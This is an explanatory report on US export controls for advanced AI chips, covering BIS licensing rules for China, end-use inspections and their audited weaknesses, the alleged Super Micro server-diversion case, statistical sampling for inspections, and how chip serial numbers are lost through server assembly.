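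The AI Diffusion Rule revised the program in January 2025, three months after it began. According to Hogan Lovells, the revised program's basic security obligations were to take effect on January 15, 2026. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and when it rescinded the rule in November 2026, it also amended part 748, which contains the validated end-user provisions. Because the 2024 program predates the Diffusion Rule, the rescission did not necessarily end it. The rescission alone does not establish whether BIS restored the 2024 conditions, kept some of the 2025 changes or dropped the data-center version.

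Probably no one has used the program, either. BIS publishes the names of its validated end users, and no data center is widely known to have won approval. Until the November rule, a data center in a country such as Malaysia had little reason to apply. An operator there might now prefer inspections and two reports a year to waiting for a license with every order.

### What exporters must disclose to sell to China

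The rule that BIS published in the Federal Register on January 15, 2026 goes into more detail about the buyer than any other current chip rule. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is well within these limits, while AMD's MI325X, at about 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, is just under the TPP limit at about 20,900. BIS will review applications to export these chips from the United States to users in China or Macau case by case if the applicant meets a list of conditions. Otherwise, it presumes denial.

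The first is a volume cap. The total performance of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received for domestic use since it went on sale. For a single model, this means China and Macau may receive up to 500,000 chips if American customers have received a million. The applicant must also show that the sales won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. A server builder that applies would presumably have to get these figures from Nvidia.

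An independent laboratory must then check the chips in the United States before each shipment. It must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. The laboratory confirms the chips' speed, memory and connections, and it may test a sample from each batch. This guards against exporters shipping chips that are faster than the license allows. The rule does not require the laboratory to record which chips it has passed, and testing only a sample would not produce a complete list.

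The other conditions concern the buyer. The applicant must describe the physical security at the buyer's premises and obtain an account of how the buyer screens its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must list any intended remote users that are in, or have a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The applicant must also verify that the buyer will not give users not disclosed in the license the weights of models trained on the chips, unless BIS agrees.

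All this information reaches BIS with the application or before export. The rule does not require regular reports on where the chips are after that, though BIS says it will check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, so it does not apply if the Chinese buyer later wants to sell the chips to another Chinese company. BIS reviews transfers within China under a presumption of denial. This makes legal resale nearly impossible, so a buyer who needs to sell has a strong reason to keep the sale secret.

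BIS expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems far too little time for an application with supply data, security plans and a list of remote users. If applicants did spend only 17 minutes, officials would learn little from their answers.

### The approval of New Matrix

A November 2026 New York Times investigation gave some idea of how well this advance disclosure works. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved H200 sales to New Matrix, a Chinese company whose Beijing-area office appeared vacant. Chinese corporate records linked its owners to Wise Road Capital, a private equity fund that Commerce had put on its trade blacklist in 2024. Mills does not include a response from Commerce. AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for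 H200 chips* (2026), a summary of the press coverage, adds that the approval let New Matrix build H200s into computers, that the company was 17 months old, and that its website showed no employees or corporate history. No one has reported how many chips New Matrix was to receive, or whether any arrived.

The case was apparently not unique. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes two approved buyers with empty offices and unknown addresses. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals.

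The January rule requires a description of the buyer's physical security, and a site visit would have been a simple way to test it. An empty office and a poor website do not prove that chips were diverted, because a company can assemble servers at a factory elsewhere and young companies often have poor websites. The approval is also a concern because New Matrix was to be an assembler, so the holders that matter would be the customers who bought its computers. A vetting process that had trouble with the assembler's address is unlikely to have done better with those customers.

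The quantities may have been small, at least at first. Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Mills, again relying on the Times, says about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong in November, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Both accounts can be true only if nearly all of those chips arrived after Kessler spoke, so the larger figure warrants some caution. Hong Kong counts as part of China under the EAR, so a buyer that moved its own chips from a Hong Kong warehouse to Shenzhen, with no change of end user or end use, would ordinarily have nothing to report under US rules.

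### Which transfers nobody has to report

The table shows which general US duties apply at each event in a chip's life. A particular license may add more duties, and other countries have their own rules, such as Malaysia's permit requirement for chips that leave its territory.

| Event | Report to the US government | Who makes it | Does it identify each chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture for an approved designer such as Nvidia | None under the quarterly duty | – | – |
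| Manufacture for other authorized designers | Quarterly report | Chip factory | No, model and quantity |
| Sale within the United States | None | – | – |
| Export from the United States | Electronic filing before departure | Exporter or its agent | No |
| Export of a high-performance computer to Computer Tier 3 | Additional report by the end of the next month | Exporter | Serial numbers of the machines |
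| Export of H200-class chips to China | License application, certifications and laboratory result | Exporter | No |
| Sale to an American-headquartered company in the five countries | Report under the exclusion | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | Depends on the required contents |
| Other reexport or local resale that needs a license | License application beforehand | Reexporter or seller | Not normally |
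| Reexport or local resale that needs no license | None | – | – |
| Move to another site in the same country, same user and use | None, outside the validated end-user program | – | – |
| Sale and leaseback with the same operator | None | – | – |
| Replacement of a failed unit abroad | Export filing if the new unit ships from the United States | Exporter | No, and nothing links it to the old unit |
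| Loss or theft | None | – | – |
| Scrapping or destruction abroad | None | – | – |

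## How do inspectors check that exported chips are still in place?

BIS can discover an unreported transfer by sending someone to look for the goods, a visit it calls an end-use check. Officials can stop a bad sale with a pre-license check, in which they visit the buyer before the shipment to see whether it is a real business with a plausible need for what it ordered. To learn whether chips have gone, they need a post-shipment verification, in which they visit after the shipment to find the goods and see how the buyer is using them.

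### The five steps of a check

In 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general, an independent office that audits the department's agencies, published two audits of these checks. The first, the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), dealt with checks related to Russia and Belarus. It divides the process into five steps:

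1. Targeting: a specialist searches export filings, licenses and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations, and proposes a check to a supervisor.
2. Scheduling: the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit through the US embassy.
3. Inspection: the officer goes to the shipment's final destination, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
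4. Documentation: within five days, the specialist records the results and a recommended rating in BIS's case system. A supervisor settles the rating and closes the check.
5. Reporting: after a bad result, the specialist puts the company on an internal watch list, which brings closer review of later license applications, and takes any further action that the rating calls for.

Before the visit, the specialist asks the exporter for documents the officer can use, typically the license, the export filing, an invoice or bill of lading, and a description or photograph of the product. None of these has to list serial numbers, and specialists aren't required to obtain them. An officer who goes to verify 200 servers may therefore know how many to expect and what they look like, but not which specific servers were exported.

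Each check receives one of three ratings. A favorable rating means that the buyer is using the goods in full compliance with the license and the regulations. An unfavorable rating means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion to another place or user. An unverified rating means that the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or had no office at its address, or because nobody could establish what had happened to the goods.

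If the rating is unfavorable, the specialist must open an investigative lead. If it is unverified, the specialist may nominate the company for BIS's public Unverified List. Exporters cannot use license exceptions to ship to companies on that list. A company that has secretly sold its chips has good reason to prefer an unverified rating to an unfavorable one, though an unverified rating doesn't prove diversion.

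### Consent and advance notice

US officers have no police powers abroad. They need the host government to allow the visit and the company to let them in, which is why the second step involves both. Advance notice lets an honest data center arrange escorts and find someone who can explain its inventory, but it also gives a dishonest holder time to prepare. Avellar and Grunewald think inspections could be scheduled or unannounced, depending on the risk and the company's record. The host government would normally have to consent to unannounced visits in advance, as part of a standing arrangement.

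Checks are hardest to arrange in China. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and its officials accompany the American officer. The ministry can delay a check without formally refusing it. BIS adopted a policy in October 2022 to discourage such delays. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List, and after 60 more days it begins the process of adding it to the Entity List. This gives a Chinese company that wants American goods a reason to press its government to allow the visit.

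BIS selected 62 shipments to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification in fiscal 2022 and 238 in fiscal 2023, which began a week before the policy did. The policy probably contributed to this increase, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions during fiscal 2023, which may explain part of it.

Better access to China does little to help officers find smuggled chips there, because they visit the buyer and address on record, and the buyer on record for a smuggled chip is usually in another country. For most AI chips, visits to places such as Malaysia and Singapore are more useful. Checks inside China matter more for chips that BIS has licensed for sale there, such as the H200s approved under the January 2026 rule.

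### What the inspector general found

The second audit, the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers China and Hong Kong. The auditors examined all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for goods sent there in fiscal 2020 to 2024, to see whether staff completed them on time and followed up on bad results. About 9.35 million exports went to China and Hong Kong in those years, so BIS selected roughly one in 14,600 for verification.

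Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in BIS's case system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. They had carried out most of the other 76, but specialists had yet to rate them and send them to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases the delay kept a Chinese company with an unsatisfactory result off the watch list, and in five it meant nobody opened an investigative lead. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case system cannot send reminders.

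The 23 missed checks were for goods worth $1.75 million in total. Indosat paid about $3.1 million for each of its Blackwell racks, so at similar prices the missed checks can't have involved many advanced chips. They are better evidence of weak management than of lost AI hardware.

BIS accepted the audit's two recommendations, to monitor checks routinely and to report their status to senior officials. But it disputed the wording of the overall finding, in which the auditors called its enforcement of the China and Hong Kong controls inadequate. BIS pointed out that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, and attributed weaknesses to the previous administration. The Office of Inspector General answered that these checks are BIS's main way to verify that nobody has diverted exported goods. BIS's objection to the wording has some merit, because the auditors did not examine criminal investigations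 or licensing decisions, but BIS did not contest the count of missed checks.

The audit of Russia-related checks began with the 2,988 end-use checks BIS recorded worldwide in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Of these, 676 primarily concerned Russia or Belarus, often because a buyer in a third country might re-export the goods there. BIS rated 544 of the 676 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The auditors reviewed every unfavorable and unverified check and 25 favorable ones, 157 in all, and interviewed the eight specialists who had selected them.

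The specialists chose their targets in different ways. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Most did not know about or use BIS's main guide to targeting, and none had carried out a formal risk assessment. They learned of rule changes, including the October 2022 chip controls, by email. A 2020 audit had already found inconsistent targeting, and BIS had agreed to write standard procedures, but the resulting guides mainly explained how to enter data.

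Supporting records were missing from the case system for 111 of the 157 checks. Specialists later found more documents for 79 of these, but they could find nothing for seven, not even the officer's trip summary. The auditors had deliberately included every bad result and few good ones, so these figures don't show how complete the files were for all 676 checks.

Follow-up was also uneven. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead. Of the companies in the 94 unverified checks, 15 were never added to the watch list, and specialists added 19 others only after the auditors asked about them. One company was added 706 days after BIS closed the check, and it could have kept applying for American goods during that time without the extra scrutiny.

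BIS agreed with four of the audit's six recommendations. It rejected a cost study of automated tools because it was already working on such tools. It also refused to assess how many risky shipments it should check, arguing that an arbitrary target would make officers rush. The Office of Inspector General replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan.

BIS made a stronger argument against comparing checks with total exports. Most US exports are outside its jurisdiction, and many others, such as farm goods, pose little security risk. The same objection applies to the one-in-14,600 figure for China, so it is a poor guide to how likely a shipment of AI servers is to be checked.

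Both audits cover all kinds of goods, and the public version of the China audit has the item categories blacked out. BIS does not appear to publish a separate count of end-use checks on AI chips either, so outsiders can't calculate what share of chip shipments officers have checked or how often they found chips missing.

The 80% favorable rate is also a poor estimate of the share of buyers who comply. BIS picks shipments that look suspicious, which should lower the rate, but a buyer who deceives the officer raises it. Checking a small random sample of AI-chip shipments as well as the suspicious ones would give a better estimate of how much diversion there is.

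Staffing limits how many checks BIS can do. BIS told the auditors that it had 11 export control officers and one analyst stationed in 10 locations during the period, plus two US-based agents who traveled to other countries. If the 11 officers had done all 2,988 checks, each would have done about 136 a year.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with the American server builder Super Micro with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Most of what follows comes from the charges and is still an allegation against Liaw and Chang.

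In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes a company in Southeast Asia that ordered servers as though for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to the company through its facilities in Taiwan. The company then had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

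Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says that they put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging for a sympathetic auditor and helping to produce false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data-center space. The leases would have hidden one of the main warning signs in BIS's May 2025 guidance, a buyer without the facilities to run what it has ordered.

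Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers for inspections, including a company audit in August 2025. That December, some of the replicas reappeared in a rented warehouse for a Commerce Department post-shipment verification, with labels and serial numbers matching the missing servers. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

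Prosecutors describe the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, which does not establish whether the officer believed it. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, so it is unclear how much the visit helped expose the scheme.

The December visit came about seven months after the half-billion dollars' worth of servers had left for China. Even a perfect inspection could have documented that loss but not prevented it, though it might still have stopped later orders.

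Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang had not appeared in court by October.

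Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026) gave November 2 as the date for Liaw's trial. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that the trial has since moved to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defense. As of December 2026, one of the three has pleaded guilty and the other two have not been tried.

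Super Micro is not a defendant. The company says that the three deceived it and that it has cut ties with them. Its independent directors have opened an investigation. According to Constantin, the company also said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

Based on this case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that a company name its representatives before the visit, so that inspectors can check their credentials at the door. Inspectors should also look for signs of tampering on labels and check that the equipment works. The strongest check they suggest is attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a built-in cryptographic key, which a copied label cannot do. But attestation takes longer than reading a label, and servers stored in boxes first need power and a suitable connection. Large numbers of AI servers stored in a warehouse for months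 are suspicious in any case, because they bring in no revenue while they sit unused.

### How many chips to check

An inspector can't examine every chip in a large data center but doesn't need to. If a share *q* of the listed chips is missing and the inspector looks for *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a fraction q of the chips is missing, each random check has a probability of 1 − q of finding a chip in place. The inspector misses the shortfall only if all *n* checks do so, which has a probability of (1 − q)^*n*. With 10% missing and 30 checks, that probability is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the inspector detects the shortfall about 96% of the time.

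| Share missing | 10 checks | 30 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Thirty checks work about as well in a data center with 100,000 chips as in one with 2,000. In very small fleets they work better than the formula suggests, because the inspector doesn't check the same chip twice. If four chips out of 40 are missing, checks on 30 different chips will find at least one missing chip 99.8% of the time.

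A small share of a large fleet can be a lot of chips. If an operator with 100,000 accelerators has sold 1,000 of them, only 1% are missing, and 30 checks would probably not reveal it. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, the inspector needs about 300 checks, or roughly three divided by the missing share. A small team can still manage that if it has access to the serial numbers.

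Checking a sample of chips works only if the list they are drawn from is correct. The inspector has to choose serial numbers from a record made before any chips went missing, then ask to see those chips. If the operator sells 10% of its chips and then lists only the rest, every listed chip will be present and no sample will reveal the shortfall. Picking chips from the racks has the same flaw, because the inspector can only pick chips that are still there.

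For most exports, the government has no such list. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's general recordkeeping rules don't require holders to keep inventory logs. Validated end users are the exception. Even without a list, a visit can expose a large mismatch, such as an order for thousands of servers at a site with room and power for only a few hundred.

The formula also holds only if the inspector always recognizes a missing unit. If a replica fools the inspector half the time, the chance of catching a 10% shortfall with 30 checks falls from 96% to 79%. If replicas always pass, the chance is zero, however large the sample. Testing 30 servers properly would therefore be more useful than reading 3,000 labels against a scheme like the one alleged in the Super Micro case.

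Checks must also be independent of each other, so the inspector should choose chips from the whole list, even though that means visiting more servers. If the inspector instead opens four servers and reads the numbers of all eight chips in each, that makes 32 readings. But if the operator sold whole servers, those readings amount to only four independent checks, and the chance of noticing that 10% are missing is about 34%.

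A missing chip does not by itself prove a violation, since it may be away for repair, but the operator should be able to show where it went. Even if inspectors find every chip on their list, they have accounted only for the listed chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, relied heavily on checking individual facilities in its early years and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. Avellar and Grunewald cite this failure as a reason to combine chip inspections with other sources of information.

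### Checking without a visit

Avellar and Grunewald compare three ways to check on chips without sending an inspector to the site. BIS could use these methods itself, and so could private auditors once BIS had accredited them.

| Method | What the inspector gets | Main weakness | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Direct access to the equipment | Travel, staff time and host-government consent | High |
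| Remote video inspection | A live view from fixed cameras | Faked or manipulated video | Medium |
| Auditor-directed walkthrough | Live video from staff who follow the auditor's instructions | Staff control the camera and the site | Medium |
| Random return request | The chip itself | Needs a registry of serial numbers and owners | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments and don't come from trials. Random return requests in particular would be new to export controls.

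Remote video inspection has a precedent in nuclear safeguards. The IAEA uses cameras sealed in housings that reveal tampering to watch nuclear material between visits. UN inspectors in Iraq also installed cameras at missile-engine test stands. In a data center, each camera would sign its footage with a key stored in its hardware, so that the auditor could tell which device had produced it. Each camera would also be in view of another. Laser scanners could monitor the same space, so that anyone faking the video would have to fool a second kind of sensor.

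Fixed cameras would suit racks that stay put for years. Once installed, the cameras require little work from the operator, and the auditor can watch for equipment leaving between inspections. They are less suitable for a warehouse that a trader rents for a month. Many operators would also object to permanent cameras whose feed a foreign government can watch, especially in rooms that hold customers' equipment.

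In a video walkthrough, which needs no permanent equipment, a staff member carries a camera through the building while the auditor decides where to go, which racks to open and which serial numbers to show. The auditor can ask the staff member to hold up a code the auditor has just made up, which makes it harder to substitute a recording or AI-generated video. Signed times and locations in the video feed add some protection. But these safeguards mostly establish that the video is live and comes from the right building. A convincing replica of a server could still pass, so the auditor should also ask for evidence that the server is running.

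In a random return request, BIS would pick a serial number from a central registry and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would identify it and send it back. A holder that failed to send the chip would face an investigation or a visit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

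Meeting the deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but air freight from a neighboring country can take less than two days. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that holders use an established carrier, which makes it harder to send the chip from an unauthorized place. Embassy staff would need secure storage and enough training to spot a copied label or a replica. They could also run an attestation test on the chip, which would be hard to do over video.

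Avellar and Grunewald think returns would add little to the work operators already do when chips fail. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. That is only about five chips a year, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

The same rate also suggests that return requests would burden small operators more than large ones. An operator with 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year, so 30 return requests would raise the number it had to remove to about 39. An operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450, so the same 30 requests would add about 7%. BIS could spread its requests across several small operators, but it would learn less about each one. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS keep spare chips to lend while the originals are away, which would reduce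 lost computing time but require BIS to buy and store the spares.

Return requests would not require an inspector to enter the building, so they might be easier to arrange than visits in some countries. A foreign company would still have to agree to comply, probably as a condition of its license, and BIS would need to know which company now held the chip. If the owner had sold it lawfully and nobody had updated the registry, the request would go to the wrong company. Delay-based location checks estimate a running chip's position from how quickly it answers a trusted server. They could help BIS decide where to send its requests, but they don't work on chips in storage or transit.

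## How does a chip's record get lost inside a server?

A list of serial numbers helps an inspector only if the numbers match the labels and readouts in the data center. An installed accelerator may have one identifier in its silicon and another on its circuit board, and the server and rack that hold it may each have their own. Different companies assign these numbers, and US export rules do not generally require anyone to keep a table that connects them.

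### Six levels of assembly

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package holds one or more dies and their memory as a single component. An H100 package has one large processor die, and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have two. A package mounted on a small circuit board forms a module or card, which is usually the smallest part a technician replaces. A multi-GPU board connects several modules. A server adds general-purpose processors, storage and a case, and a rack holds many servers.

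In a typical eight-GPU server, eight modules plug into one Nvidia baseboard. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, the GB300 NVL72, is instead divided into compute trays, each in effect a thin server. A U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruling on the rack, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), describes 18 trays, each with four GPUs and two general-purpose processors, in a cabinet with shared cooling, power and networking.

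The table shows common practice, though contracts vary, especially in what the buyer receives.

| Level | Usual identifier | Form | Who records it | Does the buyer learn what is one level down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Production lot and position on the wafer | Electronic | Chip plant, designer | – |
| Package | GPU identifier (UUID) | Electronic | Designer | No |
| Module or card | Serial number | Printed and electronic | Designer, often the integrator | Yes, by switching it on and querying it |
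| Multi-GPU board | Its own serial number | Printed and electronic | Designer, integrator | Yes, by reading each module |
| Server or tray | Integrator's serial number or service tag | Printed and electronic | Integrator, operator | Sometimes, in a build list |
| Rack | Integrator's serial number, operator's asset tag | Printed, sometimes electronic | Integrator, operator | Often, in a rack map |

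The module's serial number is the most useful of these, because both people and software can read it. A guide from Nvidia (2023) shows it on a label with a bar code, and nvidia-smi, the company's management program, also displays it. The UUID is less convenient because it matches no label on the board, though Nvidia's documentation for the program describes it as unique and permanent. The program's short listing of GPUs gives only UUIDs, so an operator who saves that listing each month has a log that nobody can later compare with the labels on the hardware.

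A serial number identifies a board, not each chip on it. Nvidia warns that several GPUs on one board may share a serial number, so a register that used serial numbers alone could count too few chips. Gaming cards may report no serial number, according to a contributor to the forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*.

The link from board to server is weaker. In a sample record in Nvidia's guide, an eight-GPU baseboard has a serial number, a part number and a production date, but the chassis fields are blank. This is unsurprising, since Nvidia makes the baseboard before another company chooses a chassis for it. On newer rack systems, however, nvidia-smi can report each GPU's chassis serial number, slot and tray. Someone with access to all 18 trays of a rack could map all 72 of its GPUs with a short script, but the rack has to be running, so a customs officer could not do this with a rack in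 a crate.

### One shipment in three records

Suppose an integrator sends 100 servers, each with eight H100s and costing $300,000, to a data center in Brazil. Nvidia's production records list 800 GPUs, the integrator's order system lists 100 servers, and the customs broker's register has one entry, with a tariff code and a total value of $30 million.

| Record | Count | What a later reader can recover | What a later reader cannot recover |
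|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's production data | 800 | Each GPU's model and serial number, and the integrator that bought it | Which server it went into, and who bought that server |
| Integrator's order | 100 | Each server's serial number, the customer, and the number of GPUs if the model number is exact | Which GPUs are in which server, without the build record |
| Customs broker's entry | 1 | Date, parties, tariff code and value | The number and type of GPUs |

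The detailed customs form may also give a quantity of 100 machines, but a reader would still need to know that each machine holds eight GPUs. Working backward from the price is unreliable, because ten Blackwell racks at the price Indosat paid would cost about $31 million and contain 720 newer, much faster chips. Weight would not distinguish the two loads either, because both weigh roughly 13 tonnes without packaging.

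A miscount can change the legal conclusion. The 800 H100s have a combined TPP of about 12.6 million, just above the November rule's 12 million threshold for data centers serving Chinese companies. A reader who assumed four GPUs per server would calculate 6.3 million and wrongly conclude that the total was below the threshold.

The records become harder to combine if the data center later sells 30 of the servers. Its inventory probably uses asset tags, which are numbers only the company uses, and it may tag whole racks instead of servers. Nvidia's list still has 800 entries, and marking the 240 GPUs that moved requires two more documents. One matches the asset tags to the integrator's serial numbers, and the other, the integrator's build record, matches those serial numbers to the GPUs.

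### What the tariff code leaves out

Customs services use tariff codes to set duties and compile trade statistics, and most countries share the first six digits. The 72-GPU rack falls under 8471.50, a code for computer processing units that also covers many other products. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification, country of origin, and eligibility* (2026) puts gaming PCs from Canada under the same ten-digit US code as the rack, and *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026) does the same with a circuit board whose one main chip combines a processor and a GPU. Trade statistics under 8471.50 therefore mix some of the world's most powerful AI hardware with gaming PCs.

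The tariff code can also change when a board is built into a server. A dispute before the U.S. Court of International Trade (2026) concerns Nvidia cryptocurrency-mining boards that were not installed in computers when they were imported. Customs classified them under 8473.30, a code for computer parts. An analyst tracking GPU boards by that code would lose them once a factory built them into servers.

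Some racks that contain servers have yet another code. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification, country of origin marking* (2024) classified a rack with six servers and seven tape units as storage. The opposite error is also possible, because a count of boxes can include machines that can't yet compute anything. For example, the agency has ruled on an AI chassis from SambaNova, a chip company, that entered the country without its AI processors or memory.

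Assemblers can supply far more detail when duties depend on it. For one product, a company gave U.S. Customs and Border Protection a parts list with costs for about 91,547 components, including 32,290 from China and 5,585 from Canada. But a list like that gives only the types, values and origins of parts, so it can be used to calculate a duty but not to find a particular GPU.

### From 3A090 to 4A090

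A chip's export control category also changes with assembly. An H100 normally moves from 3A090 to 4A090 on its way into a server. The original October 2022 wording of 4A090, set out in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), included electronic assemblies and components, so the change could happen as soon as a factory mounted the chip on a board.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security split 3A090 into paragraphs by performance and added ".z" paragraphs to nine other categories. The .z paragraphs cover goods that belong mainly in those categories but also meet the AI-chip criteria. For example, a server with controlled encryption functions may be 5A002.z. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) treats the 3A090, 4A090 and .z goods together as advanced computing items, but the change of category makes a chip harder to find in old export filings. An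 official who searches them for 3A090 alone will miss most complete servers.

The November 2026 rule closes one possible gap for chips inside other products. Under the de minimis rule, foreign-made goods with only a small share of US content are often outside US jurisdiction. Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot use this exemption if they know that a US-origin chip inside a foreign-made machine is going to a data center covered by the new remote-access control. To comply, a reseller may need to know exactly which chips are inside the machine, and the invoice may not list them.

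License applications don't supply the missing serial numbers, because their item fields have no place for them. Under eCFR's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748*, as current in June 2026, applicants give a model number, a price and a quantity in "the unit commonly used in the trade", which for an integrator would normally be servers or racks. A company applying to reexport goods must give the license under which the goods first left the United States, but only "if known", and a second-hand buyer often won't know it. The rules were looser still for parts in 2012, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* counted computers by number but assemblies and components by dollar value.

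### Assembly in several countries

The GB300 ruling also shows how contract manufacturing adds holders. Pegatron Technology Texas, part of a Taiwanese electronics group, requested the ruling for a rack that starts as finished trays from Taiwan. Workers in Mexico install the trays in a cabinet with the cooling, power module, network switch and cables, then test the rack and send it to the United States. At least one tray builder, one assembly plant and one importer therefore hold the GPUs before any data center does, along with the carriers and warehouses in between.

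Mexico imports 18 trays and exports one rack, and a U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruling puts both under tariff subheading 8471.50. A researcher who added up the units in the import and export data would get 19 machines and count the same 72 GPUs twice. The ruling also gives the rack two origins, neither of which identifies the companies that held it. The rack is treated as Taiwanese for certain extra duties, because the work in Mexico did not turn the trays into a new product, but it qualifies for preferential treatment as a North American good.

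If one corporate group runs several of these steps, its production system may track each tray through all of them. The link is more likely to be lost when a rack builder buys trays from an unrelated supplier and records only how many arrived.

### When the parts list goes out of date

Even a perfect build record lists only the parts a server had when it left the factory. When a technician replaces a failed GPU, the record still lists the old chip and omits the new one. Operators also move working parts between servers, for example to make one good server out of two broken ones, and they don't need to tell any outside company.

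If operators replace a share *r* of their GPUs each year, the chance that a machine with *n* GPUs still has its original set after *t* years is:

(1 − r)^(n × t)

At the 0.45% annual failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite from one supercomputing center, about 13% of eight-GPU servers and 73% of 72-GPU racks would have an outdated list after four years. At 2% a year, 48% of servers and nearly 100% of racks would. These estimates assume that failures are independent and that technicians replace one GPU at a time.

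An outdated list may have only one wrong entry, and the count usually stays right because a new GPU replaces the old one. An inspector can still confirm that 72 GPUs are present, but if an official asks to see a particular serial number, an honest operator may be unable to produce it. In some servers, a repair means replacing the whole multi-GPU board, which can make eight entries wrong.

### Could existing records rebuild the link?

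Much of the information already exists. Integrators keep a record of each server's configuration so that they can honor warranties and send the right spare parts. They also test servers before shipping, and software can read every GPU's serial number at that stage. Nvidia needs serial numbers for its own warranty claims. Companies will vary in how long they keep these files and whether they store serial numbers or only part numbers.

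Operators can see what hardware is currently in a server through its management controller, a small separate computer inside the machine. Nvidia's guide shows where Dell, HPE and Lenovo controllers display GPU serial numbers. It also describes Redfish, a standard interface that scripts can use to collect the same numbers from many servers. The operator of the 100 servers in Brazil could probably gather all 800 numbers in minutes. According to the guide, however, some servers have no such controller, and some controllers cannot list GPU serial numbers.

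An auditor with all three sets of files could match Nvidia's GPU sales to the integrator's servers, and those servers to the operator's racks. Differences between the build record and the current readout would show which parts had changed. Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies give inspectors a serial-number inventory and a rack map before a visit. A build record sent directly by the integrator would help check both, because the operator did not write it.

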